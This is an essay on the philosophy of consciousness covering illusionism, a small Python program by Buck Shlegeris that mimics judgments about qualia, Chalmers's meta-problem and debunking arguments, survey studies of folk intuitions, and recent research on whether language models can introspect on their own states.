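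This comparison assumes that pain was as likely to turn out identical with a state that makes us seek things as with one that makes us avoid them. Type-A physicalists, whom Cutter and Crummett set aside, deny that the first identity is conceivable. Type-B physicalists usually accept that reasoning can't exclude it, so they have to take the island more seriously. But if Mørch is right that pain necessarily makes us try to avoid it, they can say that some of the identities that would produce a mismatch were never real candidates. Dualists can use her idea too, but they still need a law to connect the trying with the movement of the hand.

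## A program that insists it has qualia

If laws of nature match people's feelings with what they say about them, we can ask whether anyone could explain what they say without mentioning the feelings. One way to find out is to build something that produces the same remarks. In 2017 the programmer Buck Shlegeris wrote a small Python program to do this. *A Software Agent Illustrating Some Features of an Illusionist Account of Consciousness* (Muehlhauser 2017) explains how it works. Luke Muehlhauser chose the theories behind it as part of an inquiry for the foundation Open Philanthropy into which beings deserve moral concern.

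The program's output amounts to three claims that people often make about their qualia: that nobody can put into words what a colour is like, that another person's colours might be the reverse of one's own, and that nobody can be wrong about their own experience. It never prints that it is conscious, or that its colours are more than its code. Muehlhauser calls the program's outputs judgments, which is fair if "judgment" has the thin sense in which zombies make judgments too.

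### How the program produces its judgments

A user types a command telling the program that it has "experienced" a colour. Each colour is just a whole number from 0 to 255, which the program stores in a list. The numbers form a wheel, so 255 is next to 0. If 20 stands for red, 21 stands for a shade very close to red.

The user can then ask questions. To answer one, the program passes a set of axioms to a theorem prover called Z3, which looks for a situation in which the axioms are true and the answer is yes, and for another in which the axioms are true and the answer is no. If only the first exists, the program prints "yes", and if only the second exists, it prints "no". If both exist, the axioms don't settle the question, and the program prints that it doesn't know or that both answers are possible.

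Z3 receives only the distances between the stored numbers. Suppose the program has stored 20, 35 and 150. Going the short way round the wheel, the first colour is 15 steps from the second and 126 steps from the third, so Z3 can prove that the first colour is more like the second than like the third. It can't prove that the first colour is 20, because 21, 36 and 151 are the same distances apart, and so are all the other rotations and mirror images of the three numbers. In total, 512 sets of numbers fit these distances, and only two of them begin with 20. So if the user asks whether the first colour is 20, the program prints "I don't know".

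Z3 also has no information about how it works or why the numbers are missing, but its axioms imply that each colour has some definite value. It therefore treats every colour as having a character of its own, which it can describe only by comparison with other colours.

Chalmers had suggested in 1990 that something like this happens in people. The eye and brain reduce light to a few contrasts, and the processes that produce speech receive only the result. We can tell that one patch is red and another green, but we have no access to how we do it, so we can only say that they look different. Chalmers added that shapes seem less mysterious than colours and tastes because the visual system preserves much more information about shape. He isn't an illusionist, but illusionists can use the same explanation.

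The second judgment follows from the same lack of information. One of the axioms implies that other agents experience the same relations between colours. If the user asks whether any two agents see a given colour in the same way, the program prints that it is possible that they do and possible that they don't. One agent's colour wheel could be rotated half a turn from another's without changing any of the distances between colours.

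This works because the wheel is perfectly regular. Human judgments of colour similarity may be irregular enough to show which colour is which, as the comparison of people with GPT-4 suggested. If so, someone who knew all the distances between colours could rule out most inversions. People who have never studied those distances would still think inversion possible, so the program's account of where the intuition comes from may be right even if its colour wheel is too simple.

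### Why the program rules out mistakes about experience

The third judgment depends on a theory of the philosopher François Kammerer. He proposes that people are born with a rough theory of perception, on which we learn about the world through experiences, and an experience can mislead us. Someone has an illusion of a thing when they are in the same mental condition as someone who perceives it accurately, but the thing isn't there. Applied to one's own experience of red, the theory leads to a contradiction:

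1. To have an illusion of experiencing red, I must be in the same mental condition as someone who accurately perceives their own experience of red, without having that experience.
2. Anyone who accurately perceives their own experience of red is having it.
3. So if I am in the same mental condition, I am having it too.
4. So I would have to be both having the experience and not having it.

The sample output that Shlegeris published with the code follows this reasoning. According to the output, someone can have an illusion of red, and the program can have the illusion that Buck is experiencing a colour, but Buck can't have the illusion that he himself is experiencing redness.

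The conclusion comes from the definition of an illusion, and would not follow if an illusion were defined as a false representation, such as a fuel gauge showing "full" when the tank is empty. On this definition, someone's brain could represent an experience of red that wasn't occurring. If Kammerer is right, people find that idea absurd because their innate theory excludes it, whether or not the theory is true. Muehlhauser notes that the program would illustrate illusionism better if it were clearly *mistaken* on this point, but he and Shlegeris decided not to do the extra work.

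### The step the program doesn't take

The program therefore doesn't show how a system comes to believe that its experiences are more than its physical workings. A system can be unable to say what red is like without believing that red isn't physical. The philosopher David Armstrong suggested one explanation in 1968, when he compared the belief that the mind isn't physical to a stage trick in which a black cloth hides a woman's head against a black background. The audience doesn't see that she has a head, and so seems to see that she has none. In the same way, someone who doesn't notice that their experience is a brain process may think they notice that it isn't one.

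Shlegeris couldn't build this step into the program, because the logic that Z3 uses can't directly express claims about how an agent reasons. It also can't represent weak or provisional beliefs. Most people assume that others see colours as they do, and drop that assumption only when somebody describes an inverted spectrum, but an axiom in Z3 stays in force whatever comes later.

Muehlhauser had hoped that a series of improved programs would reproduce so much of what people say about consciousness that we would begin to doubt there was anything more to explain. He became less optimistic. He had guessed that turning a theory into code would teach him and Shlegeris something interesting about it perhaps a fifth of the time, but it did so less often. They spent much of their effort getting the theorem prover to work. He also thought a full explanation of ten such mechanisms would be too long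 for many people to read, and the two of them stopped.

The program shows that a very simple system can make one or two familiar claims about qualia, even though no one has reason to think it feels anything. It doesn't show that people make these claims for the same reasons the program does. The philosopher Georges Rey made a related point in 1983, when he argued that a simple computer program could satisfy many of the definitions of consciousness in use at the time, although hardly anyone would think it conscious. An illusionist can say that the program is also too simple to have the illusion of qualia.

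### Illusionism and the zombic hunch

Frankish calls a physical property *quasi-phenomenal* if introspection, the mind's way of representing its own states, typically misrepresents it as a feel. On his view, a person who sees a tomato has a brain state with such a property, and introspection represents the state's many physical features and effects as one simple quality of redness. Dennett compares this to a computer desktop, where the folders correspond only loosely to anything inside the machine but let people use it without knowing how it works.

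If experiences have no feels, it seems to follow that we are zombies. Frankish accepts this if "zombie" means only a creature without feels in the philosopher's sense, but he denies that such a creature would lack an inner life. He says an inner life consists of complicated sensory states, many reactions to them, and a kind of self-awareness that makes those states seem to have feels. Zombies have all of these, so when we imagine them without an inner life, we are mistakenly imagining creatures that lack our powers of introspection.

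Most people still feel that a zombie would lack something we have. Dennett called this feeling the *zombic hunch*, admitted to having it himself, and compared it to an optical illusion that persists when we know better. But people readily accept that the two lines in an optical illusion are the same length once they have measured them, while few can take seriously the idea that their own pain is an illusion. Kammerer argues that illusionists must therefore explain why illusionism is so hard to believe. In *The illusion of conscious experience*, Kammerer (2019) says that doing this within an illusionist theory is not trivial. His account of illusions is one attempt. If our inborn theory makes it seem contradictory that we could be mistaken about our own experience, illusionism will seem contradictory too.

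### The meta-problem

The *hard problem* of consciousness is the problem of explaining why physical processes feel like anything. Chalmers (2018), in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, asks instead why we *think* there is a hard problem. He calls this the *meta-problem*, and it concerns several kinds of intuition:

- that science can't explain consciousness by explaining what the brain does
- that consciousness isn't physical
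- that Mary learns something when she sees red
- that zombies, or people with inverted colours, are possible

The meta-problem is one of the so-called easy problems, because intuitions affect what people say and judge, and cognitive scientists know in principle how to explain that. Chalmers asks for an explanation that doesn't mention consciousness, so that illusionists and their opponents can work on it together. A dualist who thinks that feelings cause bodily movements can also offer one, by describing the pattern of causes and effects without saying that some of the causes are feelings.

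Chalmers thinks nobody has a full solution yet. Any intelligent system will need some model of its own states, and the neuroscientist Michael Graziano argues that the brain's models are never fully accurate. But a self-model isn't enough to produce the puzzle. I can represent my own belief that Canberra is in Australia without feeling that no physical theory could account for it. So a solution has to explain why our models of pain and colour produce the puzzle when our models of belief mostly don't.

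Shlegeris's program provides part of an answer to this, since it represents colours as definite but indescribable. Beliefs, by contrast, are easy to describe because we can say what they are about.

### Minds that would describe themselves differently

If the puzzle comes from how human introspection works, minds with other kinds of introspection might not share it. Kammerer and Frankish (2023), in *What forms could introspective systems take?*, define introspection as a process by which a system represents its own current mental states, so that it can use the information to control what it is doing. Introspection can vary in how directly it detects those states, whether its results are more like beliefs or sensations, and how far learning can change it. They imagine people who can't detect their emotions directly. Part of the brain monitors their raised voices and the frightened faces around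 them, and makes them literally see red when they are angry.

They also describe three creatures whose introspection would characterise inner states quite differently from ours:

| Creature | How introspection characterises its states | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Phenomenalist | As simple feels and nothing else | A belief shows up as a feel, as different from other feels as red is from green |
| Neuralist | In the vocabulary of neuroscience | Dopamine levels, or how fast certain neurons fire |
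| Controller | As abilities to affect the world | In front of a threatening stranger, it can no longer talk back but can still run away |

A neuralist wouldn't have to ask how the state it finds by introspection relates to the one a brain scanner finds, because both descriptions would use the same terms. A controller might never ask what its fear is like. A phenomenalist would find its arithmetic as mysterious as we find the taste of coffee.

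Illusionists can use these creatures to suggest that the hard problem reflects one possible way of representing a mind. But a dualist can reply that the neuralist also has feelings and its introspection misses them. The examples show that judgments about feelings could vary while the rest of the mind stayed roughly the same, but they don't show which creature is judging correctly. In *How Not to Identify a Research Program Concerning Introspection*, Stoljar objects that Kammerer and Frankish define introspection too broadly for a single research programme to study it.

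### Do most people have the intuition?

If an inborn feature of the mind produces the zombic hunch, most people should have it, at least before they study philosophy. Chalmers assumes they do but calls this an empirical question. In 2018 he knew of no experiments on whether ordinary people find zombies conceivable or think Mary learns something.

In a series of studies, Sara Gottlieb and Tania Lombrozo (2018) asked people whether science could explain various mental phenomena. People thought phenomena were harder for science to explain if they were tied to subjective experience, or if a person seemed to know about them in a way nobody else can. This fits the meta-problem, but "harder for science to explain" does not mean "not physical".

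Other results suggest that people don't group experiences as philosophers do. Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery (2010) found that people were much more willing to say that a robot sees red than that it feels pain. They concluded that ordinary people have no single concept of feeling that covers both, and so no concept that would give rise to the hard problem. Chalmers replies that "see" can describe what a robot does with light, while "pain" more readily suggests a feeling. People might therefore share intuitions about particular experiences, such as that someone else's green could be their red, without having a general concept of consciousness.

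In a later, more direct test of the zombie case, Eugen Fischer and Justin Sytsma (2021) found that people judged a physical copy of a person differently when the description called it a "zombie" than when it called it a "duplicate". They argue that associations with film zombies affect what people infer about philosophical zombies, even when the description rules those associations out. Careful philosophers can avoid the word, and the example of the greener patch of wallpaper doesn't depend on it, so the result counts against untrained reactions to zombies more than against the argument itself.

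Iris Berent (2023) studied reactions to cases like Mary's in five experiments. People thought that gaining an experience such as colour vision changes a person more than learning how colour vision works, but only when the experience seemed anchored in the body, and they expected the change to be bodily. This is nearly the opposite of what Jackson needed, since he took Mary's discovery to show that something isn't physical. Berent attributes these judgments to people's tendency to treat the mind as distinct from the body and to locate a person's essence in the body. She doesn't claim that this settles what consciousness is.

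Rodrigo Díaz (2021) tested Chalmers's assumption that the intuitions behind the hard problem are widespread, and concluded that they are not. The evidence so far therefore favours varied intuitions over one that everybody shares. People do treat experience as special, but how they do so depends on the example and the wording. Chalmers had allowed for some variation, since he expected intuitions about Mary and inverted colours to be more common than intuitions about zombies. He also noted that illusionists would still need to explain the intuitions of people who have them. The variation is still awkward for anyone who says that evolution has wired the illusion into us, and for dualists who treat the intuition as an obvious fact that any theory must respect.

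### The debunking argument

Suppose that psychologists did explain why some people are convinced that they have qualia, and that the explanation made no use of qualia. Chalmers formulates the argument that illusionists could then give:

1. There is a correct explanation of our beliefs about consciousness that is independent of consciousness.
2. If there is, those beliefs are not justified.
3. So our beliefs about consciousness are not justified.

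People use the same reasoning about religion. If we could fully explain belief in gods by causes that have nothing to do with gods, believers would be right only by luck.

The argument extends the paradox of phenomenal judgment, and two of Chalmers's replies to the argument are the ones he gives to the paradox. He holds that an experience is part of the belief about it, and that acquaintance with the experience justifies the belief, whatever caused the belief. *On the Meta-Problem* (2019) agrees that acquaintance is the key to understanding consciousness, but says it is unclear how acquaintance with what we experience could provide data for a theory of experience.

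Chalmers's other reply is that "independent" has several meanings. A neuroscientist could explain my belief that there is a table in front of me by describing only my brain, and the same brain events could occur without a table if I were hallucinating. But my belief is still justified if a table caused those events. Similarly, to discredit our beliefs about consciousness, an explanation would have to show that consciousness neither causes nor makes up any part of the process that produces them. It isn't enough for the explanation to leave out the word "consciousness", or for the processes it describes to be possible without consciousness.

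This makes the argument much more threatening to epiphenomenalists, on whose view the first premise looks true, than to interactionists and Russellian monists. Many type-B physicalists can resist it too. If pain is a brain state that causes people to say they are in pain, an explanation that includes the brain state already includes the pain under another name. Frankish would answer that these physicalists have changed the subject. He doubts that, once they drop the idea that pain is private, indescribable and intrinsic, they can say what is left of the feel beyond a brain state that makes people *judge* that they have one.

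Chalmers finds a second version harder to dismiss. It is about intuitions, in the thin sense that zombies share, so he can't reply that the experience is part of them:

1. There is an explanation of our intuitions about consciousness that is independent of consciousness.
2. If so, and the intuitions are correct, they are correct by coincidence.
3. It is not a coincidence if they are correct.
4. So they are not correct.

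The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar complaint in 2008. He said that on Chalmers's theory the physical Chalmers writes papers about consciousness for no valid reason, and the papers turn out to be right by a separate miracle.

Chalmers's preferred answer is that consciousness *realises* the processes behind the intuitions, as neurons realise a computation in the brain. We can describe the computation without mentioning neurons, although neurons carry it out. Feelings might likewise carry out what a psychologist describes only as processing. But he admits that some sense of luck remains, because something other than feelings could apparently have carried out the same processes. He mentions Mørch's idea that feelings have their effects by their very nature. This could reduce the luck if only feelings could have those effects.

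White, in *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier*, doubts that the meta-problem can decide the matter, arguing that every main position can explain why people report a hard problem and that we can't tell which explanation is right without already having taken a side. Papineau, in *Response to Chalmers' 'The Meta-Problem of Consciousness'* (2019), welcomes the attention to the source of the intuitions but defends his own physicalist view against Chalmers's objections.

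Frankish (2019), in *The meta-problem is the problem of consciousness*, asks what would justify continuing to believe in consciousness once we had explained away all our intuitions about it. He thinks any answer would require extravagant metaphysics, such as a non-physical self. Tartaglia, in *What Is at Stake in Illusionism?*, argues against illusionists that if physicalism deprives our judgments about consciousness of any rational basis, it also undermines what we need to explain how we came to believe in a physical world. Tartaglia accepts that consciousness must be an illusion if physicalism is true, but rejects physicalism.

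### Is seeming to feel pain the same as feeling it?

A stick in water can look bent without being bent, but it is hard to see how something could seem to hurt without hurting. Searle argued that, in the case of consciousness, the appearance is the reality. If so, illusionism is self-refuting, because anyone under the illusion of feeling pain would be feeling pain.

Frankish replies that "seeming to feel pain" is ambiguous. It could mean having an experience that feels just like pain, in which case it hurts. But illusionists mean that introspection *represents* the person as having a painful experience, and a representation can be false. Chalmers agrees that this is coherent, and gives the example of someone who believes they see their whole surroundings in sharp detail when they see only the centre clearly. The mistake may be just a false judgment, with no second experience of sharpness behind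 it, and illusionists say the same about every feel.

Having granted that illusionism makes sense, Chalmers argues that it is false:

1. People sometimes feel pain.
2. If illusionism is true, nobody feels pain.
3. So illusionism is false.

Chalmers models this argument on G. E. Moore, who answered sceptics about the external world by holding up his hands. An illusionist will say that the first premise begs the question, and that illusionism predicts that people will find the premise obvious. Chalmers accepts the prediction but says his evidence is the pain itself, not the fact that he finds it obvious that he is in pain.

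Frankish would rather not deny, in everyday speech, that people feel pain. He compares it with saying that King Lear's anguish was heartbreaking, which is sensible to say after a performance even though nobody on the stage was in anguish. Chalmers thinks illusionists should not rely on this way of talking. It seems obvious to someone with toothache that it really hurts. Illusionists who accept this still have to explain why brain processes hurt, while those who deny it must say openly that nothing ever hurts.

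Kammerer's *How can you be so sure?* (2022) argues that the first premise lacks the kind of support Chalmers's argument needs. In a blog post, *How to Defeat Higher-Order Regress Arguments for Skepticism* (2022), Eric Schwitzgebel compares Kammerer's reasoning to an argument of Hume's. Hume said that because people make mistakes, we should slightly doubt even simple sums, then doubt that doubt, and so on until no confidence is left. Schwitzgebel thinks both arguments fail.

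The argument from pain persuades people who think nothing in an illusionist's theory could be more certain than a toothache. It gives illusionists no new reason to change their minds, because the toothache would seem just as certain if their theory were true. *Not Disillusioned* (Frankish, 2016) accepts that the intuition is powerful but recommends not trusting it while neuroscience is in its early stages. Chalmers finds illusionism more interesting than his own side of the debate but thinks his own side is right. He says neither side has a truly satisfactory answer to the charge of absurdity.

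### What language models say about their experiences

Unlike Shlegeris's program, language models can write fluent claims to have experiences that no physical theory explains. These claims are weak evidence that the models have experiences, because models learned to write by predicting human text, which often describes feelings, and developers also train them in how to describe themselves. A blog post, *Introspection in LLMs*, points out that a model that couldn't examine its own states would probably have seen few sentences admitting this in the text it learned from. It recommends testing models as psychologists test animals, with tasks they can do well only by using information about their own states. *Metacognitive Psychophysics in Humans, Animals, and AI* (2023) similarly proposes measures that separate introspection from a general tendency to give certain answers, a problem that also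 arises with blindsight. In one such test from 2025, a model must decide whether to answer a question itself or pass it to a partner, which requires some estimate of whether it knows the answer. In an informal trial reported with the blog post, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 often wrote as if it were examining itself, but this didn't improve its performance, which was marginal at best.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic (2025) inserted the pattern of internal activity for a concept into a running model and asked the model whether it noticed an unusual thought. Claude Opus 4.1 named the concept correctly about a fifth of the time under the best conditions. Copying human talk doesn't easily explain this, because the model had to use information about its own state. But the result is evidence of access, in Block's sense, and not of feeling. Cameron Berg and colleagues (2025) found that several models described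 experiences when prompted to attend to their own processing. In one model, suppressing internal features linked to deception and role-play made such descriptions more common. That counts against the idea that the model was merely role-playing, but a model that had learned from sincere human reports could produce the same words without either pretending or feeling anything.
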